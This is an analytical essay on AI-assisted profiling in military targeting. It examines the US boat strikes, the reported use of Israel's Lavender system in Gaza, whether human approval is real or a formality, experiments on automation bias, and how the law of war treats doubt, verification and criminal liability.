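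Software may have helped to find the boats. The newsletter article *Why won't the Pentagon say if it's using AI*, by theiceman, notes that the Pentagon's Maven system is designed to detect small vessels and that Southern Command has used it before. It is not publicly known whether the command used it in these strikes. The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Southern Command Completes 68th Lethal Drug Boat Strike* says that the command has embraced drones for identifying and tracking targets. But finding a boat is a different task from deciding who its crew are. Killing by category does not require AI, since an analyst could apply the three-hop rule by hand.

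The campaign also shows how hard such errors are to find. When the Coast Guard stops a boat, it can search the cargo and question the crew, but a missile kills the witnesses and scatters the packages into the sea. The survivors could have helped establish who was aboard, but the United States sent those it picked up in the first two months to other countries, where they were released. Jacobs said officials could not hold or try one of the survivors, partly because they lacked the evidence.

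*Total Whitewash* (Turse, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's latest review of civilian casualties found that the boat strikes had killed no civilians, and that government officials called the review "sickening" and a "joke". If the Pentagon classes everyone aboard as a combatant, the count will always be zero. The Pentagon's inspector general is examining whether the military followed the standard targeting cycle, but not whether the strikes were legal (CBS News, *U.S. strike on alleged drug boat kills 2, leaves 6 survivors*). More evidence may emerge from two lawsuits, one by Ecuadorian fishermen who survived a strike and the other by the families of two Trinidadians killed in another.

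### Is algorithmic profiling only a faster version?

These cases support an argument that software has changed little. All targeting infers hidden facts from signs. Even a commander who believes a witness is generalising, because he trusts the man on the grounds that similar witnesses have usually been right. Human analysts have hunches that they cannot fully explain, and nobody knows how often a drone crew is mistaken when it feels that something looks wrong. Engineers can test a classifier, keep a record of its inputs and apply the same standard to everyone. SKYNET's analysts tried to measure a false positive rate, whereas people filling a quota do not have to measure their errors. If an army accepts human judgements that are right 80 per cent of the time, it seems arbitrary to reject software that is equally accurate and works faster.

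Research on how armed forces use AI gives this argument some support. King (2024) argues in *Digital Targeting* that they have used it mainly to process data for intelligence and targeting, rather than to automate weapons. One of his cases is the American XVIII Airborne Corps, which used AI in 2022 to help Ukraine find Russian forces. The software helped to locate the Russian soldiers, but they were targets because they belonged to an invading army, which is the oldest ground for attack.

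The argument is right that inference is unavoidable and that testing is an advantage. But it compares judgements one at a time, which leaves out the effect of starting with everyone. An intelligence file starts with a lead, which already makes the person more likely than his neighbours to be a fighter. Suppose that one in three of the people named by informants is a fighter, so the odds are 1 to 2. In the worked example of the million adults, a flag multiplied the odds by 80. Applied to the informants' names, it would raise them to 40 to 1, and about 2 per cent of the flagged people would be civilians, compared with 38 per cent when the same flag was applied to the whole population.

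This assumes that the informants and the software make unrelated mistakes, which would not be true if both flagged the phone repairman because of his customers. Still, a lead adds evidence that screening lacks. Because screening starts without a lead, it differs in kind from the intelligence file, but only in degree from a signature strike, where a drone crew may watch everyone in a valley and wait for a pattern to appear.

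Profiling breaks more sharply with older practice when nobody can state the reasons for choosing a target. In August 2021 an American drone crew followed a white Toyota around Kabul for hours, then killed its driver and nine other people, including seven children. The military had believed that he was carrying explosives for Islamic State. Reporters found that he was an aid worker and that the containers he had loaded held water, and the Pentagon admitted the mistake within three weeks. The reporters could disprove the military's reasons because they were specific enough to check. If the military had cited only a high score from a random forest, reporters could still have shown that he was an aid worker, but they would have had no specific claim about what he did that day to disprove.

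Secrecy can look similar from outside, but disclosure can remedy it. A court or a congressional committee could order the Pentagon to disclose its criteria for the boat strikes, and would then have a rule it could assess. Disclosing a random forest would produce a very large number of branching conditions, which an expert could test but nobody could read as a reason for choosing a target. This difference in kind does not apply to all profiling software. An army could use a short scorecard with fixed points for each trait, and an officer could explain exactly how a man had reached the threshold.

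Profiling lets an army process far more people than older methods did, though this is a difference of degree. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says the system helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war in Iran, ten times what had been possible before. That figure covers targets in general, so it does not show how many were individuals selected by profile. When analysts had to build each file by hand, their limited time also restricted how many people an army could wrongly put on its list. Scale also changes the pattern of mistakes. An analyst who wrongly thinks that changing phones is a sign of guilt misjudges the people whose files he handles, while a model that has learned the same association raises the score of everyone in the country who has changed phones.

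Whether a system is new in any important sense therefore depends on how an army uses it. Software that applies three stated criteria to 200 men whom informants have already named is mostly a faster way to sort files. A random forest that searches millions of phone records for people nobody had suspected gives investigators no initial lead or stated reason to check, so they would have to investigate each flagged person from the beginning.

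## When human approval is a decision and when it is a formality

Armies that use profiling software tend to answer its critics by pointing to the officer who approves each attack. But the record will show the same signature whether he spent an afternoon on the file and telephoned an informant who knows the target, or glanced at a number and pressed a key.

Approval is a decision only if the officer has enough time to consider the case, evidence other than the score, and the authority to refuse, and would probably notice a bad case and stop it. Otherwise, it is a formality. The officer in the phone repairman's case may have had enough time and authority, but he only compared the file with the software's report. Both came from the same phone records, so he could not have discovered that the man's trade explained them.

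Outsiders will find it hard to tell whether an officer had a real chance of refusing. If he approves 99 names in 100, the list may be excellent, or he may not be checking it. Frequent refusals don't settle the matter either, because he must refuse civilians at a higher rate than fighters for his review to improve the list. The list in the earlier worked example held 16,000 fighters and 9,800 civilians, so 62 per cent were fighters. If an officer removed half the civilians and one fighter in twenty, that share would rise to 76 per cent. It would stay at 62 per cent if he removed a tenth of the names at random.

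### What officers said about Lavender

Lavender, the Israeli program that ranks people in Gaza, is the best documented case. *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine and Local Call, is based on anonymous accounts from six Israeli intelligence officers who served in the war and were directly involved in using AI to generate targets.

They said that in earlier wars, senior commanders were the only people the army had bombed at home with civilians around them. Before approving such an attack, an officer had to cross-check the evidence that the man was a senior member of Hamas's military wing and find out where he lived and when he was at home. After the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023, which killed about 1,200 people in Israel, the army made every member of the military wing a target for such attacks, whatever his rank. It had not routinely tracked the junior members,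 so it turned to software to find them.

Lavender rated almost all of Gaza's 2.3 million residents from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be militants. At its peak it marked 37,000 people. A senior officer whom Abraham calls B. said the number changed constantly with the threshold. On days without enough targets, officers attacked at a lower threshold, and at times the system marked police officers and civil defence workers.

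For about two weeks, officers used Lavender only as an aid. Intelligence staff then checked a random sample of several hundred marked people by hand and judged that 90 per cent had been marked correctly, and the army authorised officers to adopt the software's lists wholesale. The sources said that their superiors essentially asked them from then on to treat a mark as an order, without requiring them to find out why the software had marked someone or to look at the raw intelligence.

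A sample of several hundred is large enough to estimate accuracy to within a few percentage points, but it is less clear what the staff were checking. Abraham describes the test in one place as affiliation with Hamas and in another as membership of its military wing, and the difference matters because Hamas also ran Gaza's government. Even if the accuracy rate were exactly 90 per cent, an officer could work out only how many names were wrong, not which ones. One source said that under this protocol an officer might not know whether the machine was right about a person, but knew that "statistically it's fine".

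According to the sources, the only remaining check on a junior suspect's identity was whether the target was male. The armed groups had no women in their military wings, so a female target meant the machine had probably made a mistake. B. said he could quickly tell a man's voice from a woman's. He spent about 20 seconds on each name, reviewed dozens a day, and said he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

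The check would catch a phone that a suspect had passed to his wife. But B. said most of Lavender's mistakes arose when a suspect had given his phone to another man, such as a son or older brother, and a voice check would miss all of these cases. In the worked example, if a tenth of the wrongly flagged civilians were women, removing them would raise the share of fighters on the list only from 62 to 64 per cent.

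At 20 seconds each, one officer would need about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour shifts, to check 37,000 names. This is an illustration, because B. was describing his own practice and 37,000 was a peak figure, not a count of names that anyone reviewed. His account also suggests that lack of time does not fully explain the short checks. Even 80 names a day would have taken him less than half an hour. He no doubt had other duties, but by his account the procedure did not require him to look any further.

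Some officers defended this. B. said everyone there had lost people on 7 October, and he trusted a statistical mechanism much more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Another officer thought it was worth an officer's time to verify a senior commander but not a junior militant, and accepted that some attacks would kill the wrong people. His argument supports doing without individual decisions, which is hard to reconcile with a claim that officers were making them.

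### From a name to a house

Other programs then located the people Lavender had marked. One, called "Where's Daddy?", tracked them and alerted a targeting officer when one entered his family's home. The officer marked the house for bombing. The sources said the army attacked suspects at home, usually at night, partly because its surveillance could automatically link people to houses.

Officers copied names from Lavender's lists into the tracking programs. They began with several thousand people, including members of Hamas's elite force and anyone who had entered Israel on 7 October. One source said that within weeks they had added everyone Lavender had marked. Another recalled adding about 1,200 names one day on his own initiative because the number of attacks had dropped. Looking back, he thought this was a serious decision, and that senior officers had not made it.

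If this account is right, an officer's approval of a name could authorise a later attack, whenever the man's phone reached his home. The sources said some strikes destroyed a house when the target was not inside, because nobody had checked his location in real time.

Officers still had to consider how many civilians an attack would kill. Two sources said that in the first weeks the army allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior suspect, though it had previously allowed none for low-ranking militants. It several times authorised more than 100 civilian deaths for a battalion or brigade commander. B. said the limit for junior suspects fell from 15 to five after the first week and later rose again. While the limit was five, attacks became difficult because officers could not bomb a house when the whole family was at home.

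The officers in this account held back from some attacks. They could do so when too many people would die with the target, but the procedure gave them almost no opportunity to do so on the grounds that he might be the wrong man.

### The military's reply and the later reporting

Israel's military, the IDF, rejected these claims in a statement that The Washington Times (2024) covered on 3 April, the day Abraham's article appeared. The IDF said that Lavender was simply a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of confirmed operatives whom forces could attack. It denied using artificial intelligence to identify terrorists or predict who was one. It said that its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that he meets the legal definition, and that its procedures require an individual assessment of the military advantage and civilian harm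 expected from each strike. It also denied having any policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

The two accounts are partly compatible, because the military described its directives and the officers described what they had done. Both sides could also agree that Lavender's output was not a confirmed list, since the officers complained that the army attacked people on it without confirming them. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) observes that the military does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale.

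The Israeli military's denial that it uses software to predict who is a terrorist is harder to accept, because Colonel Yoav of Unit 8200 had described such a system in a talk the year before. In footage that Abraham obtained, he said that his unit ranked the results and set a threshold, and that "people of flesh and blood" made the decisions.

The Guardian also published the officers' claims, but this was not independent confirmation because +972 had shared its sources' accounts with the newspaper (Fortune, 2024). The Washington Post provided a fuller test in December 2024 with an investigation based on documents and interviews with more than a dozen people familiar with the military's systems. Many of them were also anonymous, so it is impossible to know whether any had spoken to Abraham too.

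The Post's sources confirmed that Lavender scored people on how likely they were to belong to a militant group. One said that at certain times the only corroboration the army required was that the target was male. The newspaper also cited Breaking the Silence, an Israeli human rights organisation that had collected soldiers' testimonies, as saying that about 15 civilian deaths were allowed for one low-level Hamas member.

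The Post's account of how long officers spent vetting targets differs from B.'s. It found that analysts took between three minutes and five hours to vet a target recommended by Lavender or Gospel, the system that proposes buildings. Before the war, the rules required two pieces of intelligence from human work to validate a Lavender prediction. Commanders reduced this to one when the war began, and an intelligence officer said that in some cases poorly trained soldiers in the Gaza division attacked people without corroborating the prediction at all. Another person familiar with the process thought it acceptable to halve the work in wartime, but said "the problem was that then they sometimes cut all the work."

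The reports suggest that review ranged from hours of work to almost nothing, and that some approvals were nominal. The Post's figures show that 20 seconds was not the general rule, but the newspaper also reported that some officers checked only that the target was male, and that some attacks had no corroboration, which is close to what B. described. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) therefore goes too far when it cites the Post to conclude that the early reports of officers having only seconds to decide were "likely incorrect".

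The Post also found a problem that more time would not have solved. An analyst could click through to the information behind a prediction, but the reports sent to senior commanders did not show whether a finding came from an algorithm or a human source. One former senior official doubted that even the people who wrote the reports always knew. A general who read such a report carefully might therefore have mistaken a repeat of the software's prediction for separate evidence that confirmed it.

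Soldiers sometimes carried out a further check before an attack, using facial recognition to compare live photographs of people inside their homes with pictures of Hamas members in the Lavender database. The Post's source said the matches seemed accurate, but some soldiers worried that nobody had confirmed that the people were still active members. A match confirms a person's identity, but not whether he should be on the list.

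It is unclear how common each kind of review was, how many names officers rejected, and how many of the 37,000 people the army attacked. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the military uses a tool with the same function as "Where's Daddy?", but could not document when and where the military used such tools or how far it combined them with other intelligence. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the London defence institute RUSI, says that outsiders cannot fully verify the reported claims without access to the systems, but that the evidence suggests the military has used AI more for speed than for accuracy.

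### Experiments on automation bias

Abraham's sources described an order to trust the software. People may also defer to a machine even when they are free to refuse. This tendency is known as automation bias, and psychologists have tested it in simulated attacks.

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, ran two experiments, one with 135 people and another online with 423. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight greyscale images for about two-thirds of a second each, with a symbol on each image showing whether the place contained enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed with them at random. They could then change their answer before choosing whether to fire a missile.

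When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their decision about whether to kill in 61.9 per cent of cases in the first experiment and 66.7 per cent in the second. Their initial identifications had been right 72 and 65 per cent of the time, but accuracy fell to 54 and 41 per cent in the rounds where the robot disagreed. The robot had warned them that it could make mistakes. Its appearance made little difference. Participants still reversed 65 per cent of their identifications when a plain machine disagreed through a text box, which looks more like targeting software.

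These people did more than simply obey a machine. They had seen each symbol for less than a second and could not see it again. Those who changed their first answer had rated their confidence in it at about 50 out of 100, compared with about 66 for those who kept theirs. Someone that unsure has good reason to consider advice he thinks is competent, and nothing in the game indicated that this advice was random. Participants were also less willing to abandon a judgement that the target was a civilian than a judgement that it was an enemy. The experiments therefore show how readily people defer when they have little other information. An officer who sees only a name and a score has even less, because he has no first impression of his own.

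In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn reported an experiment in which people could check the advice for themselves. The participants were 9,000 adults in the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Sweden, Australia, Japan, South Korea, China and Russia. They had to identify an aircraft as their own military's or an adversary's from the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. They had ten seconds in the easier rounds and seven in the harder ones, with parts of the picture obscured. In most rounds, a human analyst or an algorithm then suggested an answer, which was right or wrong at random, and participants could change their own. The researchers described some advisers as extensively tested and others as still in testing.

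Horowitz and Kahn found that people who knew a little about AI were the most prone to automation bias, trusting the algorithm too much, while those who knew more judged it better. They compare this pattern with the Dunning-Kruger effect, the tendency of beginners to overestimate their competence. Participants also changed their answers more often when they believed the adviser had been extensively tested. But few of the 9,000 participants were experts, and only 25 correctly answered the study's questions about how AI works.

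Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians from the earlier survey who were no older than 25 and had attended university. Across all the easier trials with advice from an algorithm, whether that advice was right or wrong, the cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9 per cent and the civilians in 9.0 per cent. When the researchers looked only at trials with wrong advice and adjusted for differences such as AI knowledge and practice scores, they estimated that the advice misled the cadets 8.3 per cent of the time and the civilians 18.2 per cent.

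This result is encouraging, but the cadets were volunteers, about 45 per cent of those contacted, and they took part three years after the civilians. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot prove that training made the difference. The comparison also uses only rounds in which participants could see the right answer by comparing the picture with a guide. Membership of an armed group is not visible in that way, so the result applies most directly to officers who have their own evidence to examine.

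The cadets also changed their answers almost twice as often when an adviser was described as extensively tested. That is sensible if the description is accurate. But a reported accuracy of 90 per cent would likewise make a well-trained officer trust Lavender more, even on days when his superiors had lowered the threshold and the figure no longer applied.

In another study with military participants, *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) had 62 American cadets work for three months in command exercises with either a robot or a human adviser. The cadets then had to choose how to divide deaths between soldiers and civilians in an imaginary war, a question with no answer to look up. After the adviser recommended minimising total deaths, which here meant sacrificing the civilians, 48 per cent changed their answer. Robot and human advisers had almost the same effect.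 When the adviser then recommended protecting civilians, 28 of the 30 cadets who had changed their answer changed it again.

No group in that study answered twice without advice, so some cadets may have changed their minds because they had another chance to think. Still, officers who approve strikes must make a related judgement about how many civilian deaths are acceptable, and the cadets' judgements about this were easy to move in either direction.

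None of these experiments tested experienced officers with lists of real people. An officer at war would be tired, he might have lost friends, and his commander might be demanding more targets. He would also see many more recommendations, and if most were right, his vigilance would probably decline. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people make more automation-bias errors with a system that is always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. B. gave a similar explanation for the voice check, saying that officers stopped looking for other errors once they saw that Lavender was right most of the time. But an officer who knows that a real person will die may take more care than a student in a simulation. Holbrook and colleagues say their task was not meant to resemble military procedure, and call for tests with people who have relevant expertise. The percentages from these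 studies should not be used to estimate how often officers in Gaza gave way to the software.

The comparison with Lavender is also limited because automation bias is a mistake people make when they could do otherwise, whereas Abraham's sources said the army had told them to accept the marks. Kahn and colleagues treat such instructions as a separate danger. They write that if standard procedures tell personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with the senior officers responsible and not with the operator's psychology. Their results therefore do not count against the reports about Lavender, and Holbrook's do not confirm them.

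### "A human always decides"

Armed forces call a system "human in the loop" if it cannot act until a person does. Defenders of targeting software use this to argue, roughly, that an officer approves every attack, examines the evidence himself first, and is free to refuse. They conclude that the decision is his, that the software is only a tool that helped him reach it, and that he is responsible in the same way as if he had worked from a paper file.

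There is fairly good evidence that an officer approves every attack. An Israeli intelligence official told the Post that the military requires an officer to sign off on any recommendation from its data-processing systems. Abraham's sources said they gave such approvals, and none claimed that Lavender could launch an attack by itself.

The military supports the claim that the analyst examines the evidence himself by citing its directives, which set out what analysts must do. But the Post's sources said that commanders relaxed the rules on corroboration and that some soldiers ignored them. If the sources are right, the claim is true of only some attacks, so it is not a general defence. The military would have to show that someone had examined the evidence against each man.

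There is least evidence that officers were free to refuse. A record of the names analysts rejected as mistaken, especially with their reasons, would help to establish this. The IDF statement gives no figures for rejected names. According to the statement, directives require analysts to verify targets, which implies that analysts may reject them, but the officers who spoke to Abraham said they had to treat Lavender's marks much like orders.

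Another version of the defence holds that the important decisions were made by commanders who never looked at an individual file, rather than by the officer who reviews the names. People decided to extend the target list to junior militants, chose the threshold, set the permitted number of civilian deaths, dropped the second source, and authorised the lists after seeing one sample. *Why human agency is still central to Israel's AI-powered warfare* (Goodfriend, 2024) cites experts who hold Israel's military leadership and global technology companies accountable for how the systems are used. These decisions are a good reason to hold the commanders responsible, but they do not show that anyone decided whether a particular man was a fighter.

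Anthony Downey, an academic who has written about algorithmic warfare, objects that having a "human in the loop" works as an alibi. The phone repairman's case shows how this could happen. Suppose his family establishes that he was a civilian and asks who made the mistake. The engineers reply that the score was only advice. The officer replies that the man's score was above the threshold and the procedure required nothing more. His commander replies that a trained officer approved the attack. They may all be telling the truth, but none of them judged from the evidence that the repairman belonged to the armed group.

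The objection applies only where the review is a formality. If the officer had spent four hours on the file, found a witness and been prepared to say no, "a human decided" would be accurate. Downey's critics can therefore reply that armies should make the review real through training and procedure, and that armies know how to do this. The West Point results give this reply some support. Holbrook and colleagues also cite an experiment on planning healthy meals, in which measures that made people reason for themselves reduced their overtrust in AI. According to Kahn and colleagues, nearly 60 countries had endorsed a political declaration on military AI by October 2024, under which states should train personnel to reduce the risk of automation bias.

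They can also point out that human judgement does not guarantee safety. Kahn and colleagues cite the American warship that shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988. On their account, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. An officer with real power to overrule software can do so when the software is right. This is a good reason to train officers and give them evidence, but it does not justify having officers approve names without either.

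The best example of a working procedure is the one the Israeli military used before the war. According to the Post, analysts had to confirm a target with at least two independent sources and keep the information up to date, and a senior officer and a military lawyer then had to validate it. Commanders relaxed the requirement for corroboration when they wanted more targets than it allowed. Better training on automation bias would not have prevented this, because B. already understood how little his approval was worth.

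Restoring the old standard would have taken much more staff time. The Post reports that about 300 soldiers staffed the target operation around the clock early in the war. If all of them had only reviewed Lavender's 37,000 names, they could have finished in 41 minutes at 20 seconds a name. At five hours a name, they would have needed 51 days, working 12 hours a day. Even that might not have been enough. B. said that Israel had not routinely tracked junior operatives before the war, so there may have been little independent evidence to find for many of the names. Commanders who insisted on a real decision about each man would have had to attack far fewer people.

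## How sure the law requires an attacker to be

An attacker can kill a civilian by mistake without breaking the law of war. Lawyers judge him by what he knew before the attack, what he could have found out, and how he treated any remaining doubt. The main rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions.

Under Article 50(1), if there is doubt about whether a person is a civilian, the attacker must consider him one. Under Article 57(2)(a)(i), those who plan or decide on an attack must "do everything feasible to verify" that its targets are not civilians. Many states take "feasible" to mean whatever is practicable in the circumstances, which demands much less of a patrol under fire than of a staff officer who has a week to make inquiries.

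An officer can comply with the first rule and still break the second. If he is certain that the phone repairman is a fighter, he has no doubt to resolve. But if he could have called an informant who knows the man and didn't, he has failed to verify the target, even if the repairman was building bombs.

### Which states accept these rules

The protocol had 177 parties in 2023, according to Hitoshi Nasu and Sean Watts in *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (Articles of War, 2023). The United States is not a party. Neither is Israel, as Michael Scharf and Isabelle Bazzy point out in *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes* (2026).

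The protocol also applies mainly to wars between states, whereas the repairman lives in a war between a state and an armed group. Additional Protocol II, which covers some wars of that kind, protects civilians unless and for as long as they take a direct part in hostilities, but it has no rule for cases where someone's status is in doubt. Any such rule would have to come from customary law, the practices that states generally follow because they believe the law requires them. The ICRC's study of customary law includes the duty to verify targets in both kinds of war. Its rules do not include a presumption of civilian status, though its commentary gives some support to one. Nasu and Watts consider the question unsettled.

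In its Law of War Manual, first issued in 2015, the Pentagon denied that customary law contained any presumption of civilian status and warned that such a presumption could encourage enemies to hide among civilians. It ruled out only attacks based on "merely hypothetical or speculative considerations". In July 2023 the Pentagon reversed its position. Under the amended text, commanders must presume that a person is protected unless the information available at the time indicates that the person is a lawful target. The Pentagon also added a section on feasible steps to verify targets (*Department of Defense Issues Update to DoD Law of War Manual*, Articles of War, 2023).

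Nasu and Watts think the new American presumption goes too far, and they worry that it will make soldiers hesitate in combat. The protocol's drafters replaced "presumed" with "considered" in Article 50(1), partly because several delegations wanted wording that an ordinary soldier could understand. Article 50(1) also applies only when there is doubt, whereas the American presumption applies from the start.

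That worry is weaker when staff choose targets from a database, possibly weeks before an attack. The American wording suits this kind of screening, because an army that searches a whole population starts with no particular reason to suspect most of the people in it. In the worked example of a million adults, 98 per cent were civilians, so presuming that a person was a civilian would usually be correct.

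### What the attacker must be sure of

In 2009 the ICRC published guidance on when people lose their protection from attack. Ashley Deeks, in *Predicting Enemies* (2018), summarises its three tests for whether a civilian is directly participating in hostilities. His act must inflict a certain level of harm, it must cause that harm directly, and he must intend it to help one side and hurt the other. An attacker may target him only while he is taking part, which includes travelling to and from the act.

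The guidance treats people with a "continuous combat function" differently. These are members of an armed group whose lasting role is to fight, and an army may attack them at any time, even while they sleep. The group's recruiters, fundraisers and propagandists remain civilians unless they also fight. The guidance is not binding, and the United States rejects significant parts of it. The Pentagon's manual allows attacks on anyone who is formally or functionally part of an armed group, which can include people the ICRC would protect.

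This affects what a profile has to predict. Suppose engineers train software on 500 confirmed members of a group, 200 of whom are fundraisers and drivers. The software may learn to find members very accurately and still list many people whom the ICRC considers civilians. Tests would count these as correct identifications because the people do belong to the group.

### How much doubt is too much

None of these rules expresses the required certainty as a percentage. A commentary in Lawfare notes that no authority forbids an attack merely because some doubt exists, but suggests that some doubts are too serious for anyone to decide in good faith to attack.

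States that have joined the protocol also differ on this. The United Kingdom limits the rule to cases of "substantial doubt". Under Norway's manual, soldiers weigh the doubt against the consequences of not attacking, so they may act on weaker evidence against a man who seems about to throw a grenade than against one asleep at home. On that approach, an army needs a great deal of certainty before attacking low-ranking suspects in their houses, because it usually loses little by waiting.

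Lawyers often ask what a reasonable commander would have done with the information available at the time. This standard is best known from the rule of proportionality, which forbids attacks expected to cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the military advantage. Lawyers can also use the standard to judge mistakes about a target's identity. It protects a commander who made a sensible decision that turned out badly, but not one who sincerely believed something no competent commander would have believed.

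Critics often say this standard is vague and partly circular, because what seems reasonable depends on what other commanders do. If most armies came to approve strikes on anyone with a score above 80, a commander who did the same could call himself reasonable. Defenders reply that combat varies too much for a fixed figure. Officers could also abuse a figure, for example by citing an accuracy rate from a different province.

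The standard still rules out some attacks. It is hard to imagine a reasonable commander approving a planned attack on everyone on the first list in the worked example, where 38 per cent of the names belonged to civilians. At 10 per cent the answer is less obvious and would depend on what else the commander could have checked.

### Three profiles

Suppose a drone crew sees a man carrying a rifle towards the front. If he is on his way to join an attack, he is probably already taking a direct part in hostilities. But he may be a herder guarding his animals in a region where most men own rifles. The crew can watch to see whether he joins a unit. If he goes home and puts the rifle away, he regains his protection from attack, unless other evidence shows that fighting is his regular role.

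Next, suppose phone records show that a man calls one of the group's commanders every day. The records alone are a good reason to listen to his calls, but they don't justify killing him. Calling someone is not in itself a hostile act, and the commander's doctor, brother and fundraiser could all have similar records. But if an intercepted call reveals that the man is reporting an army patrol's position so that fighters can ambush it, he is taking a direct part in hostilities.

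Finally, if software gives a man a score of 95 without reasons, the officer cannot apply the ICRC's three tests, because they concern an act and the score does not identify one. He also cannot tell whether the man fights for the group or raises money for it.

On the question of doubt, a defender of the software could reasonably argue that the law requires a well-founded belief rather than an explanation, and that scores like this would be better evidence than most informants provide if they had proved right 99 times in 100. The officer would still have a duty to verify. If he can open the underlying records or consult another source before the attack, he must do so, however accurate the software has been. If the officers' account of Lavender is right, which the Israeli military disputes, checking only that a target was male would have breached this duty wherever more checks were feasible.

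Kevin Jon Heller, a scholar of international criminal law, sorted American signature strikes in a similar way in *One Hell of a Killing Machine* (2013). He asked whether each signature that the United States had reportedly used described someone whom the law of war allows an army to attack. He considered planning attacks, handling explosives and transporting weapons adequate signatures. Being a man of military age in an area of terrorist activity was not adequate, however good the evidence, and neither was consorting with known militants. Other signatures, such as a group of armed men travelling towards the fighting, could be adequate, but only with further evidence that he thought the United States was unlikely to have before it attacked.

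Daily calls to a commander are much like consorting with militants, so they would not be enough under Heller's analysis. His method cannot assess an unexplained score, because he starts by asking what the signature is.

### Could algorithms improve compliance?

Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, argues that software could help armies identify their enemies, which they must be able to do to obey the rule of distinction. Analysts may have far more data than they can read, and they have biases. Software could assess the data systematically and find patterns that people miss. Deeks quotes Charlie Lewis, a US Army cyber officer who considers machine learning faster and more accurate than people at this work.

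She is more cautious than Lewis about the data. She compares military prediction with an algorithm for bail decisions that researchers trained on more than 500,000 defendants in New York and tested on another 200,000. The researchers knew the defendants' criminal records and whether the police had arrested them again. An army has much less information about a foreign population, especially early in a war, and may collect it unevenly. In Iraq, for example, American forces learned more from roadside bombs that failed than from those that exploded, so they had better information about the less effective bombs.

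Deeks also warns against using software for a purpose its makers did not intend. American engineers wrote a missile-defence program to fire at anything in the upper atmosphere, where they could assume every target was hostile. The military later used it at lower altitudes, where it shot down two friendly aircraft.

She proposes treating a prediction as one piece of evidence in a wider intelligence analysis. Officers should weigh it by how accurate the software has been and whether other evidence supports it. A profile used this way is a lead, and a killing that followed would not be a proxy killing if the army found independent evidence first. Her case for algorithms therefore does not support attacking people on a score alone.

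Jessica Dorsey (2025), in *Proportionality under Pressure*, accepts that such tools can help to protect civilians, but doubts that commanders will keep using their own judgement. Her main example is the "non-combatant casualty cutoff value", a number of expected civilian deaths below which officers may be able to approve a strike without asking a higher authority. Some armies had adopted such limits before they used AI. Dorsey argues that the limits encourage commanders to treat proportionality as arithmetic, and that software will strengthen this habit by producing more numbers more quickly. A commander who sees an early estimate of four deaths may stay close to that figure even after new information arrives. If he follows the software's recommendations for years, he may lose the ability to judge without them.

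Taylor Woodcock makes a related objection in *Human/Machine(-Learning) Interactions* (2024). She argues that software which recommends whether an attack is proportionate is unfit for the task because it works in a substantively different way from the legal reasoning it is supposed to support. A program can use data from past strikes to estimate how many people an attack would kill, but a commander must decide whether that many deaths would be excessive for the advantage expected from that particular attack.

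These objections apply less directly to profiling, because software can be right or wrong about whether a man fights for an armed group, which is largely a question of fact, but not about what counts as excessive. But Dorsey also warns that software can produce so many targets that staff skip verification entirely, and this applies directly to lists of people. She and Deeks could both accept a system that produced 20 leads a week for analysts to investigate. They differ more over whether armies under pressure would use it that way, and the evidence from Gaza supports Dorsey's concern.

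### Outside armed conflict

These rules apply only in armed conflict. Elsewhere, human rights law governs killing by the state and is much stricter. Under United Nations principles adopted in 1990, officials may use lethal force intentionally only when it is strictly unavoidable to protect life.

Membership of an armed group is therefore not enough to justify killing someone. Even a profile that identified members without error would not show that a particular member was about to kill someone. It could justify watching him and, with enough evidence, arresting him.

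The European Court of Human Rights applied a similar standard in *McCann v United Kingdom* (1995). In 1988 British soldiers in Gibraltar shot dead three members of the Irish Republican Army because they believed the three were about to set off a car bomb by remote control. The three were unarmed and had no detonator. The court accepted that the soldiers honestly believed they had to shoot, but found by ten votes to nine that the United Kingdom had violated the right to life, partly because the authorities had not allowed enough for the possibility that their intelligence was wrong.

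States can avoid this stricter rule by claiming to be at war. The United States makes this claim about its strikes on suspected smuggling boats. It has also long disputed that its main human rights treaty applies to its actions abroad. Human Rights Watch's *US Military Claims Legal Compliance Amid Unlawful Killings* (2026) instead treats the strikes as law enforcement and calls them extrajudicial executions. Heller concluded that most signature strikes permitted by the law of war would violate human rights law.

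### Who could face prosecution

An army can break the rules on doubt and verification without any of its members committing a crime. Under the Rome Statute, the founding treaty of the International Criminal Court (ICC), attacking civilians is a war crime only if it is intentional, and prosecutors generally have to prove both intent and knowledge. If an officer believes software that wrongly identifies a civilian as a fighter, he intends to kill a fighter. Scharf and Bazzy argue that his case would depend on whether relying on the software was a reasonable mistake.

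The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia considered such mistakes in the case of Stanislav Galić (2003), who commanded Bosnian Serb forces besieging Sarajevo. The trial judges held that where a victim's status was in doubt, prosecutors had to show that no reasonable person could have believed he was a combatant. Doubt about a victim's status therefore counts in the accused's favour at trial, even though it should have protected the victim before the attack.

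Statistical errors make knowledge particularly hard to assign. Suppose a list is 90 per cent accurate and a different officer approves each of 100 names. Each officer can say that the person he approved was probably a fighter. But if the errors are independent, the chance that all 100 are fighters is less than 1 in 30,000. The commander who authorised the list could be almost certain that it would lead to attacks on civilians, without knowing which names were wrong. Whether this amounts to knowingly directing an attack against civilians is unsettled.

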